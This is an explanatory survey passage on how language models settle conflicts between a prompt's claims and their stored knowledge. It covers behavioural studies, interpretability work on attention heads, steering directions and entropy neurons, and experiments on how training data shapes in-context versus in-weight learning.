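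Du and colleagues found that larger models generally followed the claims less, at least in the Llama and Gemma families. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow users' requests, also mostly followed the claims less than base models did. Qwen3-8B was again an exception, as its tuned version followed them about 18 points more than its base version.

### One document, an earlier answer and an instruction

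Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that much of the disagreement comes from comparing different situations. If a model sees only a document, the quality of the text should matter most. If it has already given its own answer, how well it has learned the fact should matter most. If the instructions name the source to use, they should override both. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, who personally paid for about 10,000 model calls.

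The main test used 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Each "document" was one sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer and cited no source. In one condition, the model received the sentence and the question together. In another, it answered the question first, and the user then replied with the sentence. In a smaller test of 100 questions, the model was told either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence.

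| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99 | 85 | 100 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 84 | 100 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 96 | 100 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85 | 73 | 100 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

The last two columns appear to leave out replies that gave neither answer, since the paper's breakdown by how well known the facts are would otherwise give lower figures.

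Claude answered only 52 per cent of the questions correctly without a document, so many of its switches replaced one wrong answer with another. That doesn't explain its 99 per cent, because it also followed the false sentence on 98.7 per cent of the best-known third of the questions. After it had given its own answer, the figure for that third fell to 72 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for the most obscure third. GPT-5.5 showed almost the same pattern. (The paper's safety discussion gives 94.6 per cent as GPT-5.5's figure for well-known facts, but in its results that is the figure for obscure ones, and the correct figure is 71.0.)

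The wording of the user's reply, as well as the earlier answer, may have contributed to the drop. In that condition the reply began "New source disagrees", which was missing from the document-alone prompt. Pointing out the conflict could make a model more cautious even if it had never answered before. Telling Claude in a single message what it had said earlier had a smaller effect, with 94 per cent still following the sentence. But that prompt had neither a real earlier turn nor the words announcing a conflict, so it doesn't separate the two explanations.

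Jeripity Venkata also acknowledges a problem with the wrong answers, which a program picked at random from answers of the same type. Some were impossible. One sentence made an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named John Farrow, who had been dead for decades, as the director of *Breaking Bad*, which began in 2008. A model may reject such a sentence because the claim is absurd, not because the model has the true answer firmly stored. Jeripity Venkata therefore removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the document alone. The link between how well known a fact was and how often Llama resisted after its own answer shrank by about half but remained significant.

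The effect of instructions is too large for these problems to explain, because both conditions used the same questions and false sentences. But the instruction to use the model's own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors, which may have caused some of the resistance.

### When following the document is correct

A model that repeats a false statement from a document is correct if the user asked what the document says. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) therefore tested models on the same conflicts in several tasks. One task required models only to copy a sentence from a passage, another to answer from the passage alone, and another to answer from stored knowledge alone. In the remaining tasks, the correct response was to report both answers.

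The passages contradicted the model's answer either plausibly or implausibly. For example, if a model answers that boulders thrown up by an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might be that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one that a dance party did.

Contradictions made little difference to copying. But when GPT-5.2 had to use only its own knowledge or only the passage, the source it was supposed to ignore still affected its answers. Using only its own knowledge, it was 89.2 per cent accurate with an agreeing passage, 71.8 per cent with an implausible contradiction and 33.7 per cent with a plausible one. Using only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one.

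GPT-5.5 was far better at ignoring the document in Jeripity Venkata's test, but the model was not the only difference between the two tests. Jeripity Venkata's documents were single sentences with randomly chosen answers, and the prompt warned of errors. Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from questions on which real sources disagree. They scored the answer the model had favoured beforehand as correct, although other answers were sometimes defensible too. A document may change such an answer more easily than it would change a model's answer about who directed a film.

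Confusion about the task can also cause grading errors. Researchers often use one model to grade another's answers against a reference. In one example, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was simply "yes". The response agreed, but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous, even though the task was only to check the answer against the reference.

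A model can also follow a document and tell the user that something looks wrong. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how often five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, do this. They wrote documents supporting wrong answers to 86 questions in psychology, economics and health. Without a document, every model had answered each question correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. They also used two older sets of conflicts. The models usually adopted the document's answer, except in one of the older sets, where the false claims were obvious.

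Only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) mentioned it much more often in their reasoning than in the answer shown to the user. Responses that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the stored answer. That fits the idea that noticing a conflict helps a model keep its stored answer, but a model that would have given its stored answer anyway may also mention the conflict to explain why it is departing from the document.

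### Can a model be stubborn or compliant?

Models differ in how readily they follow a prompt that contradicts their knowledge. In Du and colleagues' test, Llama 3 models generally followed false claims less than Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of similar size did. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their stored answers more often than the other three models did. It could be fair to call a model "stubborn" if such differences held across different kinds of prompts.

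Labels such as "stubborn" can describe how a language model responds to a particular kind of prompt, but they often don't describe the model in general. After giving its own answer, DeepSeek V3 followed the false sentence in the prompt 53 per cent of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 85 per cent of the time, which makes DeepSeek look more stubborn. About a quarter of DeepSeek's replies gave neither answer, but excluding them raises its figure only to 72 per cent, still below Claude's. The order reversed when the instructions said to use the model's own knowledge: DeepSeek followed the sentence 71 per cent of the time and Claude 8 per cent. No single score for stubbornness could produce both results. Qwen3-14B would also get opposite labels depending on whether the prompt ended with a question or with "Of course".

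Even with the prompt fixed, how often a model follows documents doesn't measure how well it judges them. Suppose half of a set of documents are accurate. A model that follows exactly the accurate ones and a model that follows a random half both have a rate of 50 per cent, but the first makes no mistakes and the second is wrong about half the time.

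## Where inside a transformer is the choice made?

Two models can follow documents equally often for different reasons, so researchers also study what happens inside a model between the prompt and the answer. With an open-weight model, they can record the activity in every layer, change part of it and see whether the answer changes. Most of this work uses one-sentence conflicts like the Poland prompt and models much smaller than today's best.

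### From the prompt to the last position

To answer the Poland prompt, a model has to get "London" or "Warsaw" into the residual stream at the last position, where it picks the next token. Copying "London" is simpler than recalling "Warsaw". Some attention heads find an earlier passage that matches the current words and copy whatever came next. The question repeats "the capital of Poland", so such a head can copy "London" from the first sentence.

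Recall takes more steps, which Jin, Cao and colleagues traced in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) by switching off a few layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. Switching off early feed-forward layers changed the answer's probability a lot, while switching off late ones made little or no difference. Attention mattered most in the middle and late layers, where it carries information to the last position. Jin and colleagues suggest that early feed-forward layers add facts about a country to the vector at its name, and that later attention heads retrieve the fact needed to answer the question.

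They then blocked the last position from attending to particular words. The results suggest that it first receives information about what the question asks for (a capital), then about which country, and finally an answer. When the model would otherwise have given its stored answer, hiding the false capital made that answer more likely, but hiding the country's name in the same sentence made it less likely. The false sentence therefore seems to supply both candidate answers. In the Poland prompt, the model would get "London" from the word "London" and "Warsaw" largely from the word "Poland" beside it.

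But a correct answer doesn't always come from recall. When Jin and colleagues put a true sentence about the capital before the false one, GPT-2 XL gave the true capital 97.6 per cent of the time, mostly by copying it from the true sentence. Stored knowledge may have helped it choose which sentence to copy from, though the order of the sentences may also have contributed.

### Reading the answer before the end

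The logit lens shows which answer is ahead partway through the network. It takes the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final step early:

$$z_\ell = W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell),$$

where norm and $W_U$ are the model's usual final rescaling and scoring matrix. If the score for "London" is higher than the score for "Warsaw" after layer 20, the copied answer is ahead at that point.

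Fouilhé and colleagues applied the lens to all 31 of their models, averaging over 500 prompts in each condition. In every family, the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The scores for "Google" and "Apple" both rose from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end. The copied answer began to pull ahead after the fifth layer and finished with the higher score in 96 per cent of prompts.

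The lens can only detect information that is already in the form of an output word. If a model chose a source in an early layer and turned that choice into a city much later, the lens would show nothing at first. It can also miss a lot in newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B and saw almost nothing in the first 15 layers. About half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer, and they could not explain why.

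### Memory heads and context heads

Each head adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can calculate how much that head favours one answer over the other. Yu and colleagues did this for the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B. They identified "memory heads", which consistently favoured the stored capital, and "in-context heads", which favoured the capital in the prompt.

They then multiplied the output of a single memory head by −0.7, which reversed it so that it pushed against the stored capital. The share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26 to 86 per cent, and the share of stored answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent. Strengthening the same head had a much smaller effect, raising the share of stored answers only to about 50 per cent.

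This head seems to deal with geography more than memory. The words it most strongly promotes are largely geographical, and the intervention failed on a wider set of facts, such as which company developed a product. On those facts, the intervention made both the stored answer and the prompt's answer less common.

Ortu and colleagues found that the stored answer can also gain without any head promoting it. The most active heads in their test all read from the copied word, "Google", whichever answer they helped. The heads that helped the stored answer, "Apple", mainly lowered the score of "Google" and did little to raise that of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied two of these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the share of stored answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent.

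Dotsinski and colleagues' follow-up supports this account. They replaced the repeated sentence with a question and strengthened the same two heads. Copied answers fell from 2,171 to 175 out of 4,329, but stored answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. The remaining 1,400 or so were neither, so suppressing the copied answer doesn't guarantee that the model gives the correct stored one.

Jin and colleagues made the strongest claim for a division of labour, proposing that memory heads and context heads play mutually exclusive roles. They found the heads using a form of activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal activity from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Their second prompt replaced the false capital with a placeholder for an unknown word. They inserted one head's activity from that run into the original run, kept every other head as it was, and measured how far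 the answer shifted. If this greatly weakened the false capital as an answer, that head had been helping to copy it.

They then removed the heads that worked against the source they wanted the model to use. Averaged over eight models, removing context heads raised the use of stored capitals from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, and removing memory heads raised the use of capitals in the prompt from 50.3 to 88.8 per cent. Removing heads they had identified using capitals also helped with countries' official languages.

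### Heads that change sides

An attention head can have one role in a test and another elsewhere. More than half the original prompts in Ortu and colleagues' GPT-2 test came from two categories, cars and computers, where the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite". When Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts by topic, strengthening the two heads made the stored answer win in only three categories. They found no comparable pair of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, where their best attempts raised the share of stored answers only from 15 to 22 per cent.

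Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that a head can even reverse its role on the same topic. They asked Google's small Gemma model about capitals, using prompts that either stated the wrong capital in a single sentence or argued for it in a fluent passage. They removed heads one at a time and measured how the probability of the prompt's answer changed. The table shows the four heads whose removal raised that probability most in the single-sentence version.

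| Head removed | Change with one false sentence | Change with a fluent passage |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

The last two heads work against the false capital when it appears in one sentence, and in favour of it when a passage supports it. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads". By Jin and colleagues' definition, a head that works against the prompt's answer would be a memory head, but the reversal is the same under either name.)

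Li and colleagues also built a simplified two-layer transformer that shows how one head could do both jobs. The head in the second layer can read from the word it would copy or from the subject of a stored fact. It gives the stored fact if

$$e^{a_{\text{fact}}}\,w_{\text{fact}} > e^{a_{\text{copy}}}\,w_{\text{copy}},$$

where $a$ is how strongly the head attends to each word and $w$ is how strongly it writes the corresponding answer. Suppose $a_{\text{copy}}$ is 2, $a_{\text{fact}}$ is 1 and both answers are written with a strength of 1. The two sides are then 2.7 and 7.4, so the model copies. If training had made $w_{\text{fact}}$ equal to 3, the left side would be 8.2 and the model would recall the fact. Nothing in the simplified model assesses whether the copied word is true.

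This model also helps explain why interventions can interfere with each other. The second head needs a head in the first layer to find the word to copy. If someone removes that first-layer head, the second head can no longer copy, so it recalls the fact instead. If they then remove the second head because it used to copy, they also remove the recall.

Something similar happened in Gemma. With a fluent false passage, the probability of the stored answer was 0.03. The single best intervention raised it to 0.12 and the best three together raised it to 0.24, but the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues therefore run the model twice. They record the chosen heads' activity in the first run and use it to adjust the same heads in the second, so that no adjustment depends on activity that earlier adjustments have altered. With fluent false passages on six kinds of fact, this raised Gemma's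 accuracy from 0.2 to 73.4 per cent.

### One direction for using the context

The search for heads starts from the two answers, but Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for what represents the decision to use the context or stored knowledge. Their prompts gave a false statement, such as that London is the capital of France, then an instruction to ignore the context or to listen only to it, and finally a question. A model passed only if it answered "Paris" under the first instruction and "London" under the second.

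Researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a 32-layer model, until it passed about nine times in ten. Then they patched attention outputs between pairs of runs that differed only in the instruction about which source to use. Patching layers 12 to 16 at the last position was enough to switch the answer. The prompt's answer became readable only after layer 24. So in this task the model represents which source to use well before it produces the answer, and a tool that reads only output words would detect the choice only after the model had made it.

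Minder and colleagues next asked whether the decision lay along a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16. They trained a vector $u$ of length 1 so that replacing only the part of the stream along $u$ would switch the answer:

$$\tilde{h} = (I - uu^\top)\,h_{\text{target}} + uu^\top h_{\text{source}}.$$

The first term is the current run's state without its component along $u$, and the second is the component along $u$ from the source run, which had the opposite instruction. For example, if $u = (1, 0)$, a current state of $(-5, 3)$ and a source state of $(6, 1)$ give $(6, 3)$, so only the first number of the current state changes.

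Once they had the direction, they no longer needed a second run. They deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the value along $u$ by hand, to −6 for the stored answer and 6 for the prompt's answer. The trained model gave the right answer for both settings 83 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with the written instruction.

The same direction also worked in versions of Llama 3.1 8B without this training. With it, the ordinary assistant version scored 73 per cent with no examples, well above its score with written instructions. The base version did well when the prompt contained ten worked examples, but scored zero without them. In a base version trained on the task, the direction had relatively little effect, perhaps because that training changed the weights differently. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each needed their own direction, which again transferred to other versions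 of the same model. Control was better when the prompt stated the answer outright than when the model had to work it out, for example from a sum in which the prompt redefined one number.

Llama versions that followed the instructions more accurately also showed a larger difference along $u$ between the two instructions (correlation 0.91). This suggests that the models use this direction on their own when they follow such an instruction, not only when researchers alter it.

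### Is copying easier to induce than recall?

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) built one for copying and recall from 7,642 examples covering 27 relations, such as a place's continent or a person's place of death. Each example paired two sentences containing the same wrong answer. Elkhorn Ridge is in Antarctica, but one sentence placed it in the Americas "according to records", and the other said that the Americas had become a popular source of heirloom seeds.

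They recorded the model's activations at the wrong answer, here "Americas", and averaged them separately over the irrelevant and the relevant sentences. The steering vector at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages:

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^{\text{irrelevant}} - \mu_\ell^{\text{relevant}}, \qquad \tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,v_\ell.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the activity at the wrong answer more like it would be in an irrelevant sentence, which should make the model ignore that answer. A negative $\alpha$ does the reverse.

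They tested the vector on two question sets, PopQA and EntityQuestions. To test recall, they gave the model an authoritative false statement and added the vector at strength +30. To test copying, they mentioned the wrong answer in a vague sentence about archives or logs and added the vector at strength −3. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the intended one at the best layer, with PopQA first.

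| Model | Recall restored (+30) | Copying induced (−3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66 and 53 | 34 and 38 |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74 and 74 | 46 and 39 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 25 and 36 | 15 and 17 |

(Farahani and colleagues' text gives 42 instead of 53 for Gemma2's recall on EntityQuestions and 54 instead of 46 for T5Gemma's copying on PopQA.)

Recall succeeded more often than copying in every row, but Farahani and colleagues conclude that copying is easier to induce because it needed a weaker push, worked whether they applied the push at the subject, the wrong answer or the last token, and hardly affected fluency. Inducing recall worked only when they changed the activity at the wrong answer, and it made the text less fluent. In Gemma2, the push toward recall reduced attention to the wrong answer and increased attention to the subject of the question, after which the stored answer overtook the copied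 one. At a strength of 100 in either direction, the output became incoherent.

The asymmetry may partly come from the prompt, which told the models to copy an answer from the context if there was one and to use their own knowledge otherwise. Restoring recall therefore meant working against both that instruction and the false statement. The ratio of 30 to 3 is also an inexact measure of difficulty, because each layer has its own vector, and in the two larger models the best layers for recall were earlier than those for copying.

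Other methods give mixed results. Yu and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they changed one head, but Jin and colleagues, who removed several heads, restored recall at least as well as they induced copying. Recall seems hard to restore with one small change, perhaps because many heads take part in copying, but it is not hard in general.

### Neurons that restrain copying

A few neurons in the last feed-forward layer, called entropy neurons, also affect the choice. Their output points mostly in directions that favour no particular word, so it barely changes which words rank highest. But it makes the whole vector longer, and the final rescaling then shrinks every score. This spreads the probability more evenly over the possible words and so raises entropy, the measure of that spread.

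*Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these neurons hold back copying. The researchers chose 12 in a small Microsoft model, Phi-1.5, and fixed each at its average value, so that it could no longer respond to the prompt. The model switched to copying on 0.4 per cent of the prompts where it had given its stored answer, compared with 0.2 per cent when the researchers disabled random sets of 12 other neurons. Where it had given neither answer, it switched to copying on 2.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 0.3 per cent for the random sets. In Llama 3 8B, this last figure was 6.2 per cent.

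So entropy neurons seem to restrain copying, but only slightly. Disabling them left 99.5 per cent of stored answers unchanged, and most of the effect came from cases in which the model had not settled on either source. In Mistral 7B and Pythia-1.4B, the effect was less distinctive, since 7 to 9 per cent of random sets of neurons changed answers at least as much.

### Is any of these an arbitrator?

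Every one of these interventions can change the answer, but that is weak evidence that the altered part normally makes the choice. A researcher could control the answer by adding a large number to the score of "London" just before the model picks a word, and this would reveal nothing about how the model chooses. An arbitrator that weighs reliability would have to respond to evidence about the two sources, such as how well the model has learned the fact or who wrote the sentence, and the model would have to use that response when nobody interferes.

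Minder and colleagues' direction comes closest, because models appear to use it when they follow instructions. But the instruction already specifies which source to use, so the model doesn't have to judge which is more reliable. Farahani and colleagues' vector reflects whether a sentence is relevant to the question. A relevant sentence can still be false, as all of theirs were, and the vector then pushes the model towards copying it.

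Some evidence suggests that a transformer gives more weight to stored facts it has learned well. When Yu and colleagues reversed the output of the memory head in Pythia-1.4B, the stored capital lost its advantage for countries common in the training text. It kept that advantage when they strengthened an in-context head instead. The simplest explanation is that the model adds a well-learned fact to the residual stream more strongly, so that fact determines the answer more often without any separate component comparing it with the prompt.

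On the prompt's side, researchers would need to show that a claim from a better source influences the model's answer more. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cites work that traced an effect of a source's stated authority to a late layer, but notes that the earlier studies leave open whether an unedited model uses the directions they found to choose between its sources. A direct test would take two prompts that make the same claim, one citing a high-authority source and the other a low-authority one, and swap only the model's activity along such a direction. If the direction carries the model's assessment of the source, the swap should make the model trust the claim less in the high-authority prompt and more in the low-authority one.

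## How does training set the balance between weights and context?

Nobody programs a transformer to copy "London" or to recall "Warsaw". It acquires both abilities by learning to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. At each position, the training loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p(\text{the token that actually comes next}),$$

and training nudges the weights in the direction that makes this smaller. The loss is the same whether the prediction came from the weights or from the text so far. When a biography first says that someone was born in Lyon, only the weights can supply the city. If it mentions the birthplace again two paragraphs later, the model can either recall the city or copy it. Researchers call the first ability in-weight learning, because it comes from changing the weights. The second is in-context learning, because the model adapts to the text while its weights stay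 fixed.

If recall from the weights and copying from the context always agree during training, the loss doesn't favor either. The model's behavior when they conflict can then depend on small features of the training text.

### Fifty thousand invented people

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university and a main subject. They phrased every fact in several ways and kept some phrasings for the tests, so the model couldn't pass by reciting a memorised sentence.

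The study tested the model in three ways during training. Recall questions were about people from the training text, with nothing else in the prompt. Context questions were about people the model had never encountered, and the prompt included their biographies along with two others as distractors. Conflict questions were about people from the training text, but the prompt altered the facts about them. For these, the study counted how often the model gave the stored answer and how often it gave the altered one.

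When each document had only one paragraph about a person, the model learned to recall facts but not to use the prompt. Kim and colleagues then put two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people into every document, in shuffled order. With three people in a document, copying the last city mentioned would often give the wrong person's birthplace. This time the model learned both abilities, first using the prompt and later recalling facts. This order makes sense because one copying mechanism works for everyone, while recall requires storing each person's facts separately.

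When the prompt contradicted a stored fact, this model consistently followed the prompt. It had learned the facts, since it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.998 without the altered paragraph. But whenever a fact was repeated in training, copying the earlier mention had worked as well as recalling the fact from the weights.

### One wrong fact in a hundred

Kim and colleagues next replaced 1 per cent of the facts in the earlier paragraphs with random wrong values, leaving the later paragraphs correct. The model still favoured the prompt early in training, but it shifted to its stored answers as recall improved. Copying from the prompt could now be right at most 99 per cent of the time, so recall could become more accurate than copying.

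The loss makes this gap larger than it sounds. The birth cities came from a list of 200. A model that relies only on copying does best by giving the copied city a probability of 0.99 and dividing the remaining 0.01 among the other 199. If we treat each city as one token, its average loss is

$$-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{199} \approx 0.11.$$

A model that recalls the right city with a probability of 0.997 has a loss of only 0.003.

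The shift made the model worse at using the prompt. By the end of training, it answered only 31.5 per cent of questions about unfamiliar people correctly, although the prompt contained the answers and the model had none stored. Its attention had moved from the relevant fact in the prompt to the person's name in the question. Kim and colleagues suggest that once the model made most predictions by recall, training did less to maintain the copying mechanism, which gradually deteriorated.

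They prevented most of this decline by making some people much more common than others. In a Zipf distribution, the frequency of the item with rank $r$ is

$$p(r) \propto \frac{1}{r^{\alpha}},$$

and a larger $\alpha$ means more skew. With $\alpha = 1$ and 50,000 people, the most common 5 per cent account for about 74 per cent of mentions and the rarest 5 per cent for less than half of one per cent. The model has little chance to memorise the rarest people, so copying remains useful. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about unfamiliar people at the end of training.

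| Facts altered in training | Everyone equally common | Skewed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 57.4 |

The skew has to be moderate. Context use still declined with $\alpha = 0.5$, while recall didn't develop with $\alpha = 2$ because one person took up about 61 per cent of the mentions and most others hardly appeared. Recall also failed when Kim and colleagues raised the number of people to 100,000 without skew. They attribute this to the model's limited capacity, but if the length of training stayed the same, each person also appeared half as often.

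### Preference that follows confidence

Some people appeared more often than others in the training data, so the model knew them better. When 1 per cent of the facts were wrong, the model came to favour its stored answers over conflicting prompts for the most common 5 per cent of people. It kept following the prompt for the rarest 5 per cent, including some whose facts it could recall correctly.

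This pattern needed both skew and inconsistency in the training data. With skew but no wrong facts, the model gave the stored answer for common people only 19.5 per cent of the time and the prompt's answer 69.5 per cent. With 1 per cent wrong, it gave the stored answer 97 per cent of the time and the prompt's answer 1.75 per cent. When everyone was equally common, the model had learned nearly all the facts equally well, so there were no differences in confidence to guide its preference.

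These preferences were hard to reverse after training. When Kim and colleagues doubled the output of the attention heads most involved in copying, the model trained with wrong facts still gave the stored answer 75 per cent of the time for people who appeared often in its training data.

So a transformer can learn to favour well-learned facts without anyone programming it to do so. But the rule it learned from this training text was crude. The wrong facts were random and unmarked, so the model could learn how often documents were wrong but not which ones to doubt. The stored facts also never went out of date, so a document that contradicted a well-learned fact was always mistaken. A real document might contradict one because it reports something newer, such as the result of the latest World Cup.

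### Burstiness and skew

Some of these ingredients had already appeared in experiments with pictures. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues gave a 12-layer transformer eight labelled handwritten characters, then a ninth to label. Each kind of character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy its label instead. The researchers tested copying with new characters and arbitrary labels, and memory with familiar characters that were missing from the first eight.

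More bursty sequences led to more in-context learning and less in-weight learning. Increasing the number of kinds of character from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. Giving a character several possible labels also encouraged in-context learning, as long as the label stayed the same within a sequence. When all the characters were equally common, the model never kept both abilities. With a Zipf exponent of about 1, which is roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages, it memorised the common characters and could still learn new ones from context.

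Burstiness plays much the same role as restating a fact does in the biographies. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) tested what kind of repetition a model needs to form induction heads, which find an earlier match for the current word and copy what followed it. The study varied how often a word came back after an earlier appearance, and how reliably the same word followed it again. When words came back at 10 per cent of positions, induction heads formed if the same word followed at least 30 per cent of the time. When the same word followed only 10 per cent of the time, induction heads never formed, however often words came back. Skewed word frequencies made a difference only near the boundary between these two outcomes.

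In the biographies with 1 per cent of facts wrong, repetition was still 99 per cent reliable. That may explain why the model learned to copy at first and stopped only once it had a better alternative.

### Why in-context learning can fade

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the picture experiment with up to 100 times as many training steps. Every sequence was bursty, so copying was always enough to solve the task. In-context learning still rose to a peak and then declined, while in-weight learning slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would not have noticed the decline.

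Deeper models didn't prevent the decline in in-context learning. Training on more kinds of character or on moderately skewed data delayed it, and penalising large weights seemed to stop it but also removed nearly all in-weight learning. This complicates Kim and colleagues' suggestion that weight decay, a similar penalty, contributed to the decline in their model by helping to erode the copying mechanism. In the picture experiment, the penalty preserved in-context learning when it applied to the feed-forward layers, but not when it applied only to attention. The researchers concluded that in-context and in-weight learning probably compete for space in the residual stream.

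*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) traced the change in a two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers. The strategy that took over was a hybrid. The model used its weights to decide which label belonged to a character, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two characters' labels in the prompt, the model copied the label next to the matching character early in training, but later gave the label it had memorised.

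Both strategies use the same second layer. At first, heads in layer 1 attach information about each character to the label that follows it, and heads in layer 2 find the label whose attached character matches the one being asked about. Later, the heads in layer 1 attend to the label itself, apparently adding what training has associated with that label. Layer 2 then picks the label that training has paired with the character. Once layer 2 had first formed, replacing it with its version from the end of training changed the model's behaviour very little.

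Sharing a layer also explains why in-context learning appeared at all. The network learned very slowly on data that only in-context learning could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers supplied the finished second layer from the other training run. The hybrid therefore helped to build in-context learning before replacing it. The researchers call this combination of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

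Their simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. In shortened notation, its loss is

$$\text{loss} = (E_{\text{context}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{hybrid}} + \alpha\,\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

$E_{\text{context}}$ and $E_{\text{hybrid}}$ are the remaining errors of the two strategies, $a$ and $d$ are the parts specific to each, and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of competition. In-context learning develops faster because $a$ is smaller than $d$. But even when its error reaches zero, a loss of $\mu E_{\text{hybrid}}$ remains, so training keeps improving the hybrid. The last term increases the loss when both strategies are present, and $a$ eventually shrinks to zero. If $\mu$ is zero, the $\mu E_{\text{hybrid}}$ loss disappears and in-context learning can last.

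Differences in handwriting seem to handicap in-context learning on the pictures. Each character had 20 different drawings, so the one in the prompt was rarely identical to the one the model had to classify. When Singh and colleagues used the same drawing for both, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a larger, 12-layer model.

The biography results fit this account. Names matched exactly, and the model kept preferring the prompt as long as the copied facts were always correct. When 1 per cent of those facts were wrong, copying could never be fully reliable, and the model's preference shifted away from the prompt.

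In *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) reach a related result with a model in which a gate chooses between an in-weight and an in-context predictor. They derive conditions on the training data under which in-context learning appears and later disappears. A full transformer behaved similarly on their simplified data.

However, fading may not require two competing mechanisms. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) studied models that predict the next $y$ from several noisy examples of a linear rule, $y = \beta \cdot x$. The training prompts use a fixed set of rules, so a model minimizes its loss by working out which of them produced the examples. That strategy fails on new rules, yet models first learn to handle new rules and only later become tied to the training rules.

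Turnbull and Simon show that the general solution is approximately a simpler version of the memorised one. A model first learns the average of the training rules, then a simple formula that estimates almost any rule from the examples, and finally the finer details of the training set. Even models that can't develop new internal features went through these stages. In 12-layer transformers, removing one of the finer statistical patterns from a set of 256 training rules kept the models general throughout training. In this account, the general ability is a stage on the way to memorising. The theory covers only linear rules, and Singh's two-layer network contained two strategies that shared parts, so the explanation may differ from task to task.

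### Do real language models follow the same course?

Kim and colleagues looked for the same pattern in training checkpoints of two open language models, Pythia and Olmo, using questions about capitals. Both models learned to use the prompt before they could recall the facts. When the prompt contradicted a stored fact, they first favoured the prompt and later shifted towards the stored answer. Larger Pythia models shifted further, and Pythia-6.9B could still use information about invented countries at the end of training, as expected from the skewed biographies.

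By then, when the capital stored in Pythia-6.9B's weights conflicted with the one in the prompt, the model gave the stored capital 87 per cent of the time and the prompt's capital 5 per cent. Rewording a question can change such results by 80 points or more. The change during training is better evidence than these figures because the test stayed the same. But many other things change as a model trains, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

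A fact's popularity has a similar effect in newer models. Jeripity Venkata found that, after models had given their own answer, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity lowered their odds of following a contradictory document by 31 to 40 per cent.

There is also evidence that in-context learning fades during ordinary language training. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) tested whether checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of models trained on natural text, could infer a word's part of speech from its sentence. It reports that one form of this ability fell to chance after fairly few training steps, while another declined much more slowly.

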